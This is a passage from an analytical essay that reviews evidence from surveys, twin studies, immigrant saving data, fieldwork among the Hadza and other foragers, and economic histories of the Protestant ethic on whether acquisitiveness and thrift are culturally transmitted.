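These rankings are compatible with Ger and Belk's results, since people in one country can care more about wealth than people in neighbouring countries do and still rank it near the bottom of their own values. But the rankings make it hard to believe that most cultures openly teach people to put wealth and power first. Schwartz and Bardi explained the common order partly by groups' need for cooperation, which gives them reason to discourage members from dominating one another. A norm against domination would lower people's stated interest in power, whether or not it weakened their desire for it. It could also coexist with narrower norms, such as the view that a man should leave his children more than he inherited,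 which a question about being rich and giving orders would largely miss.

### Hard times in childhood

Inglehart's scarcity hypothesis holds that people value most what is in short supply, so those who lack safety and income care most about getting them. His socialization hypothesis holds that people's basic values are largely fixed by adulthood. A generation that grew up in a depression would therefore go on worrying about money after the country became rich, and national values would change mainly as older people died. Inglehart (2007) adds that values reflect how secure people feel, which depends on welfare institutions and the general mood as well as on income.

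This theory explains lasting differences between generations, but not necessarily by cultural transmission. A girl who often went hungry might worry about money for the rest of her life even if no adult told her that money was important. Her children might learn the worry from her, and only then would it be cultural in the sense used here. A survey that finds older people more anxious about money than younger ones doesn't show whether the difference comes from their experiences or from what others taught them.

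The rise in materialism among German students fits the scarcity hypothesis only loosely, and it came too fast for the socialization hypothesis to explain. Ger and Belk's German students came from Saarbrücken, near the French border, or attended a business school in France. Most of them had probably grown up in West Germany, much like the students who scored 54.0 a few years earlier. If the rise was real, it must have come from something that affects people near adulthood, such as what they saw around them or heard from their peers.

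American trends are also hard to explain by scarcity. Over the three decades that Twenge and Kasser studied, high school seniors came to care more about money although the country grew richer. Materialism was higher among classes that had experienced more unemployment and divorce in society during childhood, and more spending on advertising during adolescence. In an interview in the Ernest Becker Foundation's *Tim Kasser*, Kasser says he thinks one of the two main sources of materialism is social modelling, meaning that people grow up surrounded by the message that money and purchases bring happiness and success. The trends are consistent with that, but many things in American life changed over the same period, and any two that rose together will be correlated.

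### What twins can show

Twin studies try to separate the influence of genes from that of upbringing. Identical twins have the same genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. If genes affect a trait, identical twins should be more alike. Let *r_I* be the correlation between identical twins and *r_F* the correlation between fraternal twins. The simplest method then divides the variation in the trait into three parts:

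genes = 2(*r_I* − *r_F*)

shared environment = 2*r_F* − *r_I*

everything else = 1 − *r_I*.

If the materialism scores of identical twins correlate at 0.5 and those of fraternal twins at 0.4, the twin method attributes 20 percent of the variation to genes and 30 percent to what the twins shared, such as their parents and home. The remaining 50 percent comes from measurement error and experiences that only one twin had.

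Giddens, Schermer and Vernon (2009) gave twins a questionnaire on materialism and attributed the differences in their scores largely to family environment. One would expect this if parents pass on their attitudes to possessions by example and instruction.

Studies of Schwartz's values give a more mixed picture. Schermer and colleagues (2008), in *Phenotypic, Genetic, and Environmental Properties of the Portrait Values Questionnaire*, studied 695 Australian twins and estimated that genes accounted for 10.8 percent of the variation in power, the lowest figure among the nine values that showed any genetic influence. Environmental factors best explained the variation in the tenth value, achievement. *Values in Middle Childhood* studied 174 pairs of seven-year-old twins in Israel. It attributed 47 percent of the variation in self-enhancement, which combines power and achievement, to genes, none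 to the home the twins shared, and the rest to experiences they did not share.

The Israeli sample, however, is too small to rule out a family contribution. If half of the pairs were identical, the estimate of shared environment from the simple formulas above would have a margin of error of about 43 percentage points either way, so a family contribution of 30 percent could have come out as zero by chance. The Australian result depends on a reliable questionnaire, because careless answers make twins look less alike, which lowers the estimate for genes and raises the one for unshared experience.

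The method also depends on assumptions that may be false. The Infinitesimal's *Twin heritability models can tell you whatever you want to hear* lists several influences that the standard model leaves out, including environments that identical twins share more than fraternal twins do, and people's tendency to marry partners like themselves. The first makes genes look too important. The second has the opposite effect, because when spouses resemble each other genetically, fraternal twins share more than half of the relevant genes, and the method wrongly attributes the extra similarity to upbringing. This second bias matters here if thrifty people tend to marry each other.

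Even a perfect twin study would miss much of culture, because twin studies explain why people in one population differ from each other and cannot detect a norm that the whole population shares. If every school and newspaper in a country taught children that they should get rich, and all the children learned it equally well, the norm would contribute nothing to the differences between them, however strongly it influenced them all.

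### What migrants save

Carroll, whose model assumes that the rich value wealth for its own sake, was among the first to study saving by comparing immigrant groups within one country. *Are There Cultural Effects on Saving?* (Carroll, Rhee and Rhee, 1994) compared immigrants to Canada from different cultures and found no evidence that culture affected how much they saved.

Carroll, Rhee and Rhee (1998) then turned to the United States census. *Does Cultural Origin Affect Saving Behavior?* found clear differences between immigrants from different countries, but these did not match the saving rates of those countries. Immigrants from high-saving Asian countries saved no more than other immigrants. Either national saving rates depend mostly on factors other than culture, such as taxes, pensions and economic growth, or people who emigrate differ from those who stay.

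Twenty years later, British data gave a different result. Costa-Font, Giuliano and Ozcan (2018), in *The cultural origin of saving behavior*, criticise the Canadian study for its small sample, its poor measure of wealth and its use of broad regions instead of countries. The Canadian study also covered only people who had migrated themselves, and moving abroad can disrupt anyone's finances. Costa-Font and colleagues used a large household survey that also identified immigrants' children and grandchildren. They matched each person to the average saving rate in their family's country of origin between 1990 and 2010, and tested whether that rate predicted how much the person saved each month in Britain. They adjusted for income, education, occupation, age, number of children, region and other factors.

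People whose families came from high-saving countries saved more. The estimates imply that a saving rate ten percentage points higher in the country of origin went with roughly 16 percent more saved a month by immigrants, 13 percent more by their children and 9 percent more by their grandchildren. Estimates based on changes in wealth, which do not rely on what people say they save, also linked higher saving to families from high-saving countries.

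The decline over the generations is roughly what Bisin and Verdier's basic model would produce if parents passed on their norm about three quarters of the time and the other children copied people in the wider population, but the estimates are too imprecise to confirm this. The figure for grandchildren was only marginally significant, and it lost significance when the researchers also adjusted for the father's education and regional trends. The survey classes people as third-generation immigrants even if only one grandparent was born abroad, so many of them may have picked up little of that country's norms.

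Culture explains very little of the difference in saving between individuals in this study. A one-standard-deviation increase in the home country's saving rate was associated with a 0.051-standard-deviation increase in the saving of first-generation immigrants. The corresponding figures were 0.124 for income and 0.104 for a college degree. The effect of origin was about two fifths as large as that of income and half as large as that of a degree. The paper's text, which UCLA Anderson Review repeats, seems to swap these two comparisons.

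National saving rates are also a crude measure of what families teach, because they include the savings of companies and governments as well as households. UCLA Anderson Review names Ireland and China among the high-saving countries, but foreign companies book large profits in Ireland, which raise its saving rate regardless of what Irish parents teach. Errors like this would usually hide a real cultural effect, but they could also create a false one if a few large immigrant groups happened to save more for other reasons, such as having relatives who could help them buy a house.

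The British study comes closest to the test of culture described earlier, although it cannot separate the effect of norms from that of inherited genes. It also measures saving, which is not the same as acquisitiveness. A granddaughter of immigrants from China who saves an extra £20 a month may have learned from her family to fear debt, and may want no more possessions than her neighbours do.

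## Field studies of societies that discourage accumulation

Most of the people in these surveys and savings records could keep what they earned. In some hunting and gathering societies, anyone who has more than others soon has to give part of it up. Anthropologists disagree about whether people there lack the desire to accumulate or only the opportunity.

### How a camp stops its members from getting rich

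The Hadza live around Lake Eyasi in northern Tanzania, in camps of about thirty people that move every few weeks. The anthropologist James Woodburn, who first worked among them in the late 1950s, argued in 1982 that people have to keep asserting equality like theirs, because it does not come about by default. The Hadza assert it mainly through demand sharing, in which those who have less ask, often loudly, for a share of what others have. *Evolutionary Origins of the Endowment Effect* (Apicella, Azevedo and colleagues, 2014) compares the effect of demand sharing to a tax of nearly 100 percent, and notes that it applies to tools as well as food, so a person with two knives can expect someone to claim one.

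Hadza men also lose possessions by gambling. They throw bark discs and bet things like arrows, knives and pipes. Woodburn noticed that winners came under pressure to go on playing, so few men held on to their winnings for long. He thought it paradoxical that a game driven by the desire to win prevented anyone from accumulating possessions.

The Ju/'hoansi of the Kalahari, also called the !Kung, deliberately belittle successful hunters. Richard Lee learned this in the 1960s when he bought an enormous ox for a Christmas feast and one person after another told him it was a bag of bones. They then ate it with great enjoyment. One man explained that a young hunter who kills a lot of meat starts to think of himself as a chief, so people call his meat worthless to make him gentle. Some good hunters stop hunting for a time so that others can have the credit.

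Thomson, Lew-Levy and colleagues (*Fiercely Egalitarian*, 2025) looked for such practices in 666 paragraphs of ethnography about four African groups. Among the Hadza, the San (who include the Ju/'hoansi) and the Mbuti of the Congo rainforest, people who disliked a domineering neighbour could move to another camp. Frequent moves also limited everyone's property to what they could carry. The Okiek of Kenya and Tanzania were less strict. Their lineages own the rights to honey in particular tracts of forest, hives and livestock pass down the male line, and some people build up wealth in honey and cattle.

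The anthropologist Christopher Boehm compared several dozen small societies in 1993 and found sanctions that ranged from mockery to ostracism and, occasionally, killing. He concluded that foragers want power and status as much as other people do, and that the majority unite to stop anyone who tries to gain them. A community would hardly need so many sanctions if its members had no wish to get ahead. Laws (2022), in *Egalitarianism*, adds that people in sharing societies sometimes hide what they have so that nobody will ask for it.

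### Few wants or few chances

Marshall Sahlins had given a very different account at a conference in 1966. He called hunter-gatherers "the original affluent society" because they could easily satisfy all their material wants. He argued that people can do this either by producing a lot or by desiring little, and that hunters did it by desiring little. His main evidence was how little they worked. Adults in two Aboriginal camps in northern Australia spent four or five hours a day getting and preparing food, and Lee's early figures for the Ju/'hoansi came to about 15 hours a week.

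David Kaplan criticised these data in 2000. The Australian observations lasted two weeks or less, the researchers had persuaded people to live on wild food for the study, and one of the camps had no children to feed. Lee's 15 hours covered hunting and gathering but left out cracking nuts, cooking and making tools. When Lee later included such tasks, the total came to more than 40 hours. Kaplan also cited evidence of hunger and high infant mortality, which is hard to reconcile with affluence.

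Even reliable figures for short working hours would not have shown that people wanted little, because a man has less reason to hunt for extra meat if he knows his neighbours will claim it.

A recent experiment tested what the Hadza do when nobody can make demands on them. Smith, Stibbard-Hawkes and colleagues (2025), in *The 'I' in Egalitarianism*, gave people more or fewer food tokens than an anonymous campmate, then let them give tokens away or take some of the other person's. Each token was worth a banana chip. According to Washington State University's *Study tests notions of sharing among hunter-gatherers*, 117 adults took part. Of those who started with more, 41 percent gave some away and 30 percent took more. Of those who started with less, 59 percent took tokens, often more than they needed to make the shares equal, and the most common choice was to take everything.

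Baylor University's *Hunter-Gatherer 'Egalitarianism' Is More Complicated Than We Thought* reports researchers' conclusion that Hadza sharing depends less on a love of equality than on demands from people who have less. In it, Duncan Stibbard-Hawkes says that neighbours tell anyone with a big pile of food to hand some over, and that "when everyone does this, the result is equality".

Demand sharing allows people to take from a richer campmate, so the 59 percent may not have been greedy. It is a weaker excuse for the 30 percent who were ahead and still took more. But the Hadza are often hungry, and a hungry person who wants more banana chips does not want more than they need now. The game is good evidence against an inborn taste for equal shares but weaker evidence of acquisitiveness.

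Another set of experiments suggests that generosity among the Hadza depends more on the camp than on the person. Participants could put honey-filled straws into a common pot. Science News' *The way hunter-gatherers share food shows how cooperation evolved* reports that as people moved between camps, their contributions followed the norms of the group rather than their own preferences. Unlike the immigrants' grandchildren in Britain, who still showed traces of a distant country's saving habits, these Hadza adjusted to the people they were living with. They may have adopted each camp's norm as their own, or just done what their neighbours expected.

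### Collecting goods in order to give them away

*Human prestige psychology can promote adaptive inequality in social influence* cites archaeological evidence of slavery and other inequality among foragers on the Pacific Northwest coast of North America, who lived largely by fishing. Chiefs there held potlatches, feasts at which they claimed titles before guests from other groups. In return for acting as witnesses, the guests received gifts that included blankets, canoes and engraved sheets of copper. A rival who could not give as generously in return lost standing.

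The number of blankets given away at potlatches among the Kwakwaka'wakw of British Columbia grew from hundreds in the early nineteenth century to tens of thousands in the early twentieth, according to the anthropologist Helen Codere's 1950 history. Over that period, trade and wage work made blankets much easier to get, and epidemics killed so many people that more of the survivors could compete for titles. People therefore accumulated far more than their grandparents had, although the norm that a chief must give may not have changed. Canada banned the potlatch from 1885 to 1951, partly because officials and missionaries thought it kept people from learning thrift.

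In parts of Melanesia, leaders whom anthropologists call big men had to earn their position. Sahlins described the typical career in 1963. An ambitious man works hard in his gardens, marries women who can help him raise pigs, lends to people who will owe him support, and gives feasts in the name of his followers. If he demands too much from them, they desert him. In the 1970s a big man named Ongka, from the Mount Hagen area of Papua New Guinea, spent years gathering about 600 pigs, along with cash, cattle and a truck, for a single ceremonial gift. He told the recipients that he had knocked them down by giving so much.

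Ongka might score extremely low on a materialism questionnaire like Ger and Belk's, which counts unwillingness to share as materialism. Yet he was plainly trying to gain prestige, which went beyond his daily needs and which he kept after the pigs were gone. These cases are therefore examples of acquisitiveness aimed at status. They are evidence against a universal love of possessions, but they fit easily with an evolved desire for rank that each culture teaches people to satisfy differently.

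The same wish may be present, though less openly, among the Hadza. In *Hadza meat sharing* (2001), Kristen Hawkes and colleagues report that a hunter has little control over who eats the large animals he kills, and suggest that he hunts partly to gain a reputation as a desirable neighbour. Wood and Marlowe (2013), in *Household and kin provisioning by Hadza men*, found instead that large game went disproportionately to the hunter's own household, which would give him the more ordinary motive of feeding his family. Stibbard-Hawkes and von Rueden (2025), in *Egalitarianism is not Equality*, propose defining such societies as ones in which most people can successfully defend their own access to resources, status and autonomy. A society could meet that definition even if everyone in it wanted wealth or rank.

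### Bargaining games in fifteen societies

If markets teach people to be selfish, those who rarely use them should be the most generous. Joseph Henrich and a team of anthropologists and economists collected evidence on this in fifteen small-scale societies and published their first results in 2001. They used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and a second accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, neither gets anything. The sum was worth at least a day's wages.

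Average offers ranged from 26 percent among the Machiguenga, who farm and forage in the Peruvian Amazon, to 58 percent among the whalers of Lamalera in Indonesia. The researchers ranked the societies by how much people relied on markets and by how much they gained from cooperating outside the family. The two rankings together accounted for 68 percent of the variation in average offers. People in societies with more market exchange tended to offer more, while individuals' wealth, age or sex predicted little about their offers.

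Marlowe, who played these games with the Hadza in 2002, reasoned that if their food sharing reflected a strong sense of fairness, they would divide the money equally. But *What Explains Hadza Food Sharing?* (2004) reports that the Hadza were less willing to share than people in complex societies, and least willing in small camps. One interpretation is that markets give people practice in dealing fairly with strangers, whereas Hadza sharing depends on someone being there to ask.

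The ultimatum game is an imperfect measure of generosity, because even a selfish player has reason to offer half if he expects the other player to reject less. For example, if he thinks an offer of 20 percent has an even chance of acceptance and an equal split is certain to be accepted, the low offer would earn him 40 percent of the money on average, compared with 50 percent for the equal split. Among the Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea, some players refused even offers of more than half, probably because accepting a large gift there obligates the recipient.

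Fifteen societies is also a small sample, the societies differ in many ways besides trade, and the market ranking relied on the researchers' own judgement. A second round of studies, published in 2010, instead measured the share of a household's diet that came from the market. Offers were again more equal where people bought more of their food. Neither round measured how much people wanted to accumulate, and market experience might make people both fairer in dividing a windfall and more interested in owning things. In the token experiment, Hadza who knew more about market societies took less from others when they already had more, but were more accepting of inequality in general.

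### The endowment effect among the Hadza

Apicella and colleagues studied attachment to possessions more directly through the endowment effect, the tendency to value an object more because one owns it. In a 1989 experiment by Jack Knetsch, some people received a mug they could exchange for a chocolate bar, and others received a chocolate bar they could exchange for a mug. About 90 percent of each group kept what they had, while people who chose freely between the two split roughly evenly.

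Some Hadza have much more contact with markets than others. Camps near the village of Mangola are within reach of the safari parks, and the number of tourist vehicles visiting rose from about one a week in the 1995 high season to between 10 and 20 in 2010. Hadza there make extra bows and arrows to sell, and buy food and alcohol in the village. Tourists rarely reach camps on the far side of the lake or to the southeast, because finding one can take days of driving off-road.

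The researchers tested 46 adults in the high-contact area and 45 elsewhere. Each person received a randomly chosen packet of biscuits and could swap it for another flavour, then did the same with cigarette lighters of different colours. Without an endowment effect, half the participants should trade, even if one item is more popular. If a share *p* prefer the first item, people who receive it trade with probability 1 − *p* and people who receive the second trade with probability *p*. The average is ½(1 − *p*) + ½*p* = ½.

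People in the low-contact camps traded 53 percent of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from half, while those in the high-contact camps traded 25 percent of the time. The difference was similar for biscuits and lighters.

People may keep an object simply because it is already in their hand or because they think the experimenter chose it for them, so the researchers also varied the procedure. In one version they handed over the item. In the other they left both items on the ground and assigned one by tossing a coin. The gap between the two areas was about 32 percentage points when the item was handed over and 21 with the coin toss. Apicella and colleagues' *Online Appendix to Evolutionary Origins of the Endowment Effect* (2013) shows that the low-contact group was not perfectly consistent. Only 5 of its 16 participants traded in the coin-toss version with lighters, although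 a group that small could produce that result by chance.

Nobody assigned the Hadza to camps at random, so people who were already attached to their belongings might have moved towards Mangola. But this sorting could explain the result only if it were almost complete. If attached people never trade and everyone else trades half the time, half of the people near Mangola would have to be attached, and almost nobody elsewhere. Apicella and colleagues found that only 3.8 percent of social ties linked the high-contact camps with those west of the lake, which suggests that few people had moved between them, but they give no figure for the southeastern camps. Once the researchers accounted for area, trading also did not vary with distance from the village, although people who lived closer should have found it easier to move there.

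Another weakness is the small number of camps. The study covered eight, three of which had high contact, and one of the other five contributed only one person. With that person excluded, even if every high-contact camp traded less than each of the other four, labelling the camps at random would produce that ordering one time in 35. Anything else that the camps near Mangola had in common could also explain the gap.

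The result is still among the better evidence that attachment to possessions depends on surroundings, because the two groups share a language, a history and most of their customs. But the Hadza near Mangola had sold goods, worked for pay, come across new products and watched Westerners interact with one another, and Apicella and colleagues stress that they cannot say which of these caused the difference. It could be cultural transmission, if people copied the Westerners, or individual experience, if bad bargains had taught them to be wary of swaps. The experiment also tests whether people keep what they have, not whether they want more, since a woman who keeps a red lighter instead of swapping it for a blue one isn't trying to own more lighters.

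It is also unclear which group's behaviour needs a cultural explanation. Young American children and some captive monkeys show the endowment effect too. Apicella and colleagues suggest that the monkeys may have acquired it when they were trained to trade tokens in a laboratory, or that the effect may be ancient and hunter-gatherer culture may suppress it. If culture does suppress it, contact with markets would have weakened a norm of sharing and let an evolved attachment to possessions reappear. The researchers also suggest that early humans lacked the effect, but The Open Encyclopedia of Anthropology reports that anthropologists have become cautious about treating living foragers as representative of the distant past.

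### Meat that rots and knives that last

Restraint may also be good planning. If a hunter kills an animal that yields 100 kilograms of meat, and his family can eat only 10 before the rest spoils, he loses nothing by giving away the other 90. He may need his neighbours' meat later. If each hunter kills a large animal on 3 percent of days, a family that depends on one hunter has a 19 percent chance of getting such meat in a given week, while a camp that shares the kills of ten hunters has an 88 percent chance.

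Hawkes (1993), in *Why Hunter-Gatherers Work*, found that this insurance argument did not fit the evidence from the !Kung, the Hadza or the Ache of Paraguay. She suggested that people may give food away because refusing would cause them too much trouble. This is still a practical reason to share, but the trouble comes from other people rather than from the climate or the game animals.

Storage seems to matter a great deal. The fishing peoples of the Northwest coast dried salmon, lived in permanent winter villages, and had chiefs and slaves. The Datoga herd cattle on the same land as the Hadza, trade with them and sometimes marry them, but they pass their wealth to their heirs and have marked inequality. Thomson and colleagues point out that the two groups' norms have remained distinct despite this contact. A cow keeps its value for years and can be moved between camps, so the Datoga can benefit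 from accumulation in a way that hunters cannot.

A spare knife, however, is light and does not rot, so ecology alone cannot easily explain why a Hadza with two knives should have to give one up. Demand sharing can explain it. The practice works because people agree that asking is legitimate and refusing is stingy. Once everyone expects such demands, making a second knife is a waste of effort, even for someone who wants several. The norm therefore limits accumulation by making it less worthwhile, whether or not it also changes what people want.

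People who stop moving provide a better test, because their circumstances change before their upbringing does. Some !Kung who settled down came to rely on stored food, and according to the studies that Thomson and colleagues review, differences in wealth and more centralised leadership followed. The Tsimane of Bolivia, who farm as well as forage, are a partial exception. They move less than the Hadza and have become more involved in markets, but they still penalise stinginess. By 2015, researchers had found no decline in how widely they shared food.

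## Historical evidence on ethics of work and saving

The German sociologist Max Weber believed that some Protestants in early modern Europe lived under a norm almost opposite to that of the Hadza, which required them to keep earning after they had enough and forbade them to enjoy the money. Economists and historians still disagree about whether the Protestant norm made anyone richer.

### From the calling to compulsory saving

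In *The Protestant Ethic and the Spirit of Capitalism*, Weber (1905) wanted to explain why some people came to believe that they had a duty to increase their capital. He did not think that Protestants were greedier than other people. He wrote that greed is as old as human history, and that a Neapolitan cab driver felt it more intensely than an Englishman did. When an associate suggested to Jacob Fugger, an early sixteenth-century banker, that he had made enough money and should retire, Fugger answered that he wanted to make money as long as he could. Weber attributed this to personal inclination. Benjamin Franklin, by contrast, was spreading an acquisitive norm when he told his readers that time is money and treated wasting it as a moral failing.

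Weber traced the norm to Martin Luther's idea of a calling. Medieval Catholics had thought that monks lived a higher life than cobblers or merchants, but Luther taught that doing one's everyday work was the best way to please God. This teaching gave nobody a reason to get rich because, as Weber pointed out, Luther wanted people to stay in the station where God had put them and thought that pursuing gain beyond one's needs showed a lack of grace.

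John Calvin's followers believed that God had decided before the creation whom to save and that nothing anyone did could change it, which made them anxious to know whether they were among the chosen. Calvin's answer was to trust in God, but Weber argued that most people could not live with this. Their pastors told them that doubts about their salvation came from the devil and recommended intense activity in the world as the best cure. Good works could not earn salvation, but people who worked steadily and well could take this as a sign that God was acting through them. Calvinists had to keep their whole lives in order because they could not confess their sins and start again, as Catholics could.

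Profit could also be a sign of God's favour. Weber relied most on the English minister Richard Baxter, who taught that if God shows a Christian a lawful way to earn more, it is wrong to choose a less profitable one. A Christian could "labour to be rich for God, though not for the flesh and sin". Baxter condemned luxury, idle talk and even sleeping longer than health required. On this view, a rich man was only a trustee who had to account to God for every penny.

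People who work hard and are not allowed to spend much have little choice but to save. Suppose two cloth merchants each start with £1,000 and earn 10 percent a year on their capital. One spends 90 percent of his profits and the other 40 percent. After 30 years the first has about £1,350 and the second about £5,740. The second merchant may not want anything the money could buy, and would probably score low on a materialism questionnaire.

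Weber thought that economic conditions alone could not explain this norm. Florence was the financial centre of Europe in the fourteenth and fifteenth centuries, yet people there at best tolerated making money for its own sake, and rich men left large sums to the Church to ease their consciences. In eighteenth-century Pennsylvania, where money was so scarce that trade risked reverting to barter, Franklin could present doing so as a duty. This contrast is good evidence that commerce does not automatically produce an acquisitive norm, but weaker evidence that Calvinism was the source of this one, since Florence and Pennsylvania differed in many other ways. Baxter's sermons are also an uncertain guide to how people behaved, since his frequent warnings against idleness may have been a response to idle parishioners.

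Franklin was not a Calvinist, but he recalled in his autobiography that his strict Calvinist father had often quoted a biblical proverb promising that a man diligent in his business would stand before kings. Weber concluded that the norm could outlast the belief behind it. If so, Franklin is an example of vertical transmission, although the evidence is one man's memory of his childhood.

Weber claimed less than many people attribute to him. He called it foolish to say that only the Reformation could have produced this attitude to money, and admitted that nobody could measure exactly how much it had increased saving.

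### The mower who stopped early

According to Weber, employers often found that people who had never learned this norm worked less when their pay went up. His example is a man who mows 2½ acres a day at 1 mark an acre and so earns 2½ marks. At harvest time his employer raises the rate to 1¼ marks, hoping he will work faster. The man could easily mow 3 acres and earn 3¾ marks, but he mows only 2 and earns the same 2½ marks as before. Weber thought such a man asks how much he must work to earn his usual wage rather than how much he could earn. He called this attitude traditionalism, and concluded that people do not "by nature" want to earn more and more.

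An economist can explain the mower without mentioning norms. A higher rate gives him a reason to mow more, since each additional acre earns more, but it also makes him richer for the same work, so he can take more time off. If the second effect is stronger, he works less as his pay rises, which economists call a backward-bending labour supply curve. According to *The Transformation of Labor Supply in the Pre-Industrial World*, this was usual at very low incomes before industrialisation. The mower's choice shows only that he preferred free time to the extra 1¼ marks he would have earned for a third acre.

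The mower's choice is still unusual, because he used the whole raise to work less. He could have mowed 2.2 acres, earned 2¾ marks and still worked less than before. He must have had almost no use for more money to prefer exactly 2½ marks. Perhaps the village shop sold nothing else that he wanted. He may have feared that the employer would cut the rate again if he saw men earning 3¾ marks. Or he may have learned from his father that 2½ marks was a decent day's wage and that only a grasping man would want more. Only the last explanation involves a norm about earning, and the mower's wages and acreage are consistent with all three.

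Weber's remarks about young women in German workshops are better evidence, because they concern people who responded differently to the same incentives. Employers complained that unmarried women would not give up their old methods even when new ones would have earned them more. The main exceptions were women from Pietist homes, who belonged to a devout movement within German Protestantism. They concentrated, calculated what they could earn and spent little. Weber credited their religious upbringing, but he was mainly repeating what employers said. Pietist parents may also have differed from others in more than religion, for example by teaching their daughters to read.

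### Bibles and incomes in Prussia

The best-known modern challenge to Weber centres on reading. Luther wanted every town to have schools so that boys and girls could read the Bible. In *Was Weber Wrong?*, the economists Becker and Woessmann (2009) argue that Protestants became richer because these schools also taught them skills that were useful at work. They used records from the 452 counties of Prussia in the 1870s and 1880s. Counties that were more than 80 percent Protestant paid 9.1 percent more income tax per head than those that were less than 20 percent Protestant. The literacy rate was 8 percentage points higher in an all-Protestant county than in an all-Catholic one.

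Places that adopted Protestantism may already have been different, so Becker and Woessmann looked for a cause of Protestantism that was unrelated to prosperity. They chose distance from Wittenberg, where Luther began the Reformation, because the movement spread outwards from there. They estimated that with each additional 100 kilometres, the Protestant share was 9.5 points lower and the literacy rate about 1.8 points lower. If distance affected literacy only through religion, dividing 1.8 by 9.5 implies that literacy was about 19 points higher in an all-Protestant county than it would have been if the county were all Catholic. Supporting that assumption, they found that before 1517 the counties near Wittenberg had no more universities, monasteries or important trading cities than those farther away.

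Becker and Woessmann then compared counties with the same literacy rate, and the Protestant advantage in income disappeared. Protestant counties paid 0.07 marks less tax per head than similar Catholic ones, compared with an average of 1.98 marks. Given the margin of error, a Protestant advantage of up to about 6 percent is still possible.

This comparison may hide part of the effect Weber had in mind. If parents with a strong work ethic were more likely to send their children to school, some of the benefit attributed to literacy came from the work ethic, as Becker and Woessmann acknowledge. Their schooling explanation is also disputed. Edwards (2016) reanalysed the same Prussian data with what he considers a more appropriate version of Becker and Woessmann's method, and concluded that the evidence contradicts the schooling explanation.

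Prussia is a poor place to test Weber's own theory. In 1817, just before the state merged its Protestant churches, 94 percent of Prussian Protestants were Lutherans. Weber thought Luther's idea of a calling encouraged people to accept their lot. He also believed that by his own time people had to work hard and pursue profit whether or not they were religious. The Prussian figures are better evidence about the popular version of his theory, in which Protestants in general get rich because they work harder and save more.

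### Longer hours, but no larger cities

Cantoni (2015), in *The Economic Effects of the Protestant Reformation*, followed the populations of 272 cities in the German lands from 1300 to 1900. He found no effect of Protestantism on their growth, and the estimate was precise enough to make a large effect unlikely.

Studies of people's working lives and votes do find an effect. Spenkuch (2017), in *Religion and work*, compared Protestants and Catholics in present-day Germany. People can choose their religion, and those who like hard work might be drawn to one church, so he relied on a peace treaty of 1555 that let rulers decide the faith of their territories. Those decisions still affect which church people in an area belong to, and they could hardly have depended on how hard today's residents want to work. Protestants seemed to work longer hours, but Spenkuch found no evidence that Protestantism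 raised hourly wages. If Protestants' main advantage were better schooling, one would expect higher hourly wages rather than longer hours.

*Religion and earnings* also does not support the idea that Protestants are better paid for the same work. Among Germans working full time in four survey years between 1997 and 2011, Catholics earned more than comparable Protestants, by 4 percent among men and 3 percent among women.

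In the sixteenth century, part of what had been a single region in western Switzerland had to adopt Protestantism, while the rest stayed Catholic. Basten and Betz (2013), in *Beyond Work Ethic*, compared referendum votes on either side of this religious border, assuming that neighbouring villages were otherwise much alike. They estimate that Protestantism reduced support for more leisure by 14 percentage points, for redistribution by 5 and for government intervention in the economy by 7.

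The effect on votes about leisure was twice as large as the effect on votes about intervention, which suggests that votes against longer holidays did not only express dislike of government rules. The working-paper version of *Beyond work ethic* put the three effects at 12, 7 and 6 points, so the result about leisure does not depend heavily on the method's details. That version also linked Protestant attitudes to higher incomes and more inequality, though the effect on average income did not hold up in every draft. The main weakness is that the two sides had different governments for more than two centuries after the split, so people may have learned their attitudes from those governments as well as from their churches.

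There is also some evidence that unemployment is especially distressing for Protestants, from University of Groningen research described in Religion & Liberty Online's *Does the Protestant Work Ethic Exist?* One would expect this of people who think of work as a duty and not just a source of income.

These results can all be true, because a change in how people work may barely affect the size of their city. Suppose a city of 10,000 people grows by 0.30 percent a year, reaching about 24,600 after three centuries. If its people become Protestant, work longer and produce 5 percent more, the city might eventually support 5 percent more inhabitants. Its average growth over the three centuries would then be about 0.32 percent a year, and wars, epidemics and new trade routes could easily hide the difference. Longer hours might also make people richer without attracting newcomers.

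Cantoni's result is harder to reconcile with the strongest version of Weber's theory. Savings compound, so if Protestants had consistently saved and invested much more than Catholics, the gap between their cities should have widened each century. It might have stayed small if Protestants invested elsewhere, or if Catholic merchants had to copy Protestant methods to stay in business. Unless one of these explanations is true, Cantoni's result is evidence that the ethic had less effect on accumulation than on working hours.

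### Monks who worked like Puritans

The Reformation might also have changed little because some Catholics already had a similar ethic. The Cistercians, a monastic order founded in 1098, were known for hard work and thrift, and Weber named them among the forerunners of the Puritans. *Pre-Reformation Roots of the Protestant Ethic* (Andersen, Bentzen and colleagues, 2013) suggests that the monks' neighbours learned these values from them. English counties with more Cistercian monasteries had faster productivity growth from the thirteenth century onwards. According to ScienceNordic, the researchers looked at 40 counties and used population growth between 1377 and 1801 as their measure.

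The effect lasted after Henry VIII closed the monasteries in the 1530s, and was about the same size before and after 1600, so it cannot have come only from the monks' own labour. Andersen and colleagues also found that the values Weber described are more common today in parts of Europe that once had Cistercian monasteries. But the monks also drained land, built mills and bred sheep, which could have helped later owners whatever they believed. Forty counties are too few to rule this out with much confidence.

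In a later article, Andersen (2017) concludes that Weber was probably wrong to trace these values to the Reformation but right that religious teaching could affect economic performance. This fits Cantoni's result, since if people were already diligent, a Reformation that preached diligence would not have made their cities grow faster. The Cistercian result also relies on population, so it is harder to accept that result while arguing that population is too crude a measure for Cantoni's purpose.

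### Working more in order to buy more

The historian Jan de Vries (1994), in *The Industrial Revolution and the Industrious Revolution*, argues that households in northwest Europe began to work harder because there were more goods to enjoy, whereas Weber's Puritans worked hard but were not supposed to enjoy the proceeds. These households spent less time making things for their own use and more time earning money to buy things. A woman might stop weaving the family's cloth, spin yarn for a merchant and use her wages to buy cotton, tea and sugar. De Vries calls this change the industrious revolution and argues that it came before the Industrial Revolution. The desire for more goods would explain why later mowers wanted to earn more than 2½ marks, even without any religious influence.

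English people seem to have worked much longer hours by 1800. The historian Hans-Joachim Voth estimated working hours from court witnesses' accounts of what they had been doing at particular times. Jane Takes On History's *Why Work If You Can't Buy Anything?* (2020) gives his figures as 2,288 to 2,631 hours a year in 1760 (about 44–51 a week) and 3,366 to 3,538 in 1803 (about 65–68 a week). After Voth adjusted his estimates for other evidence, the increase was still at least 20 percent.

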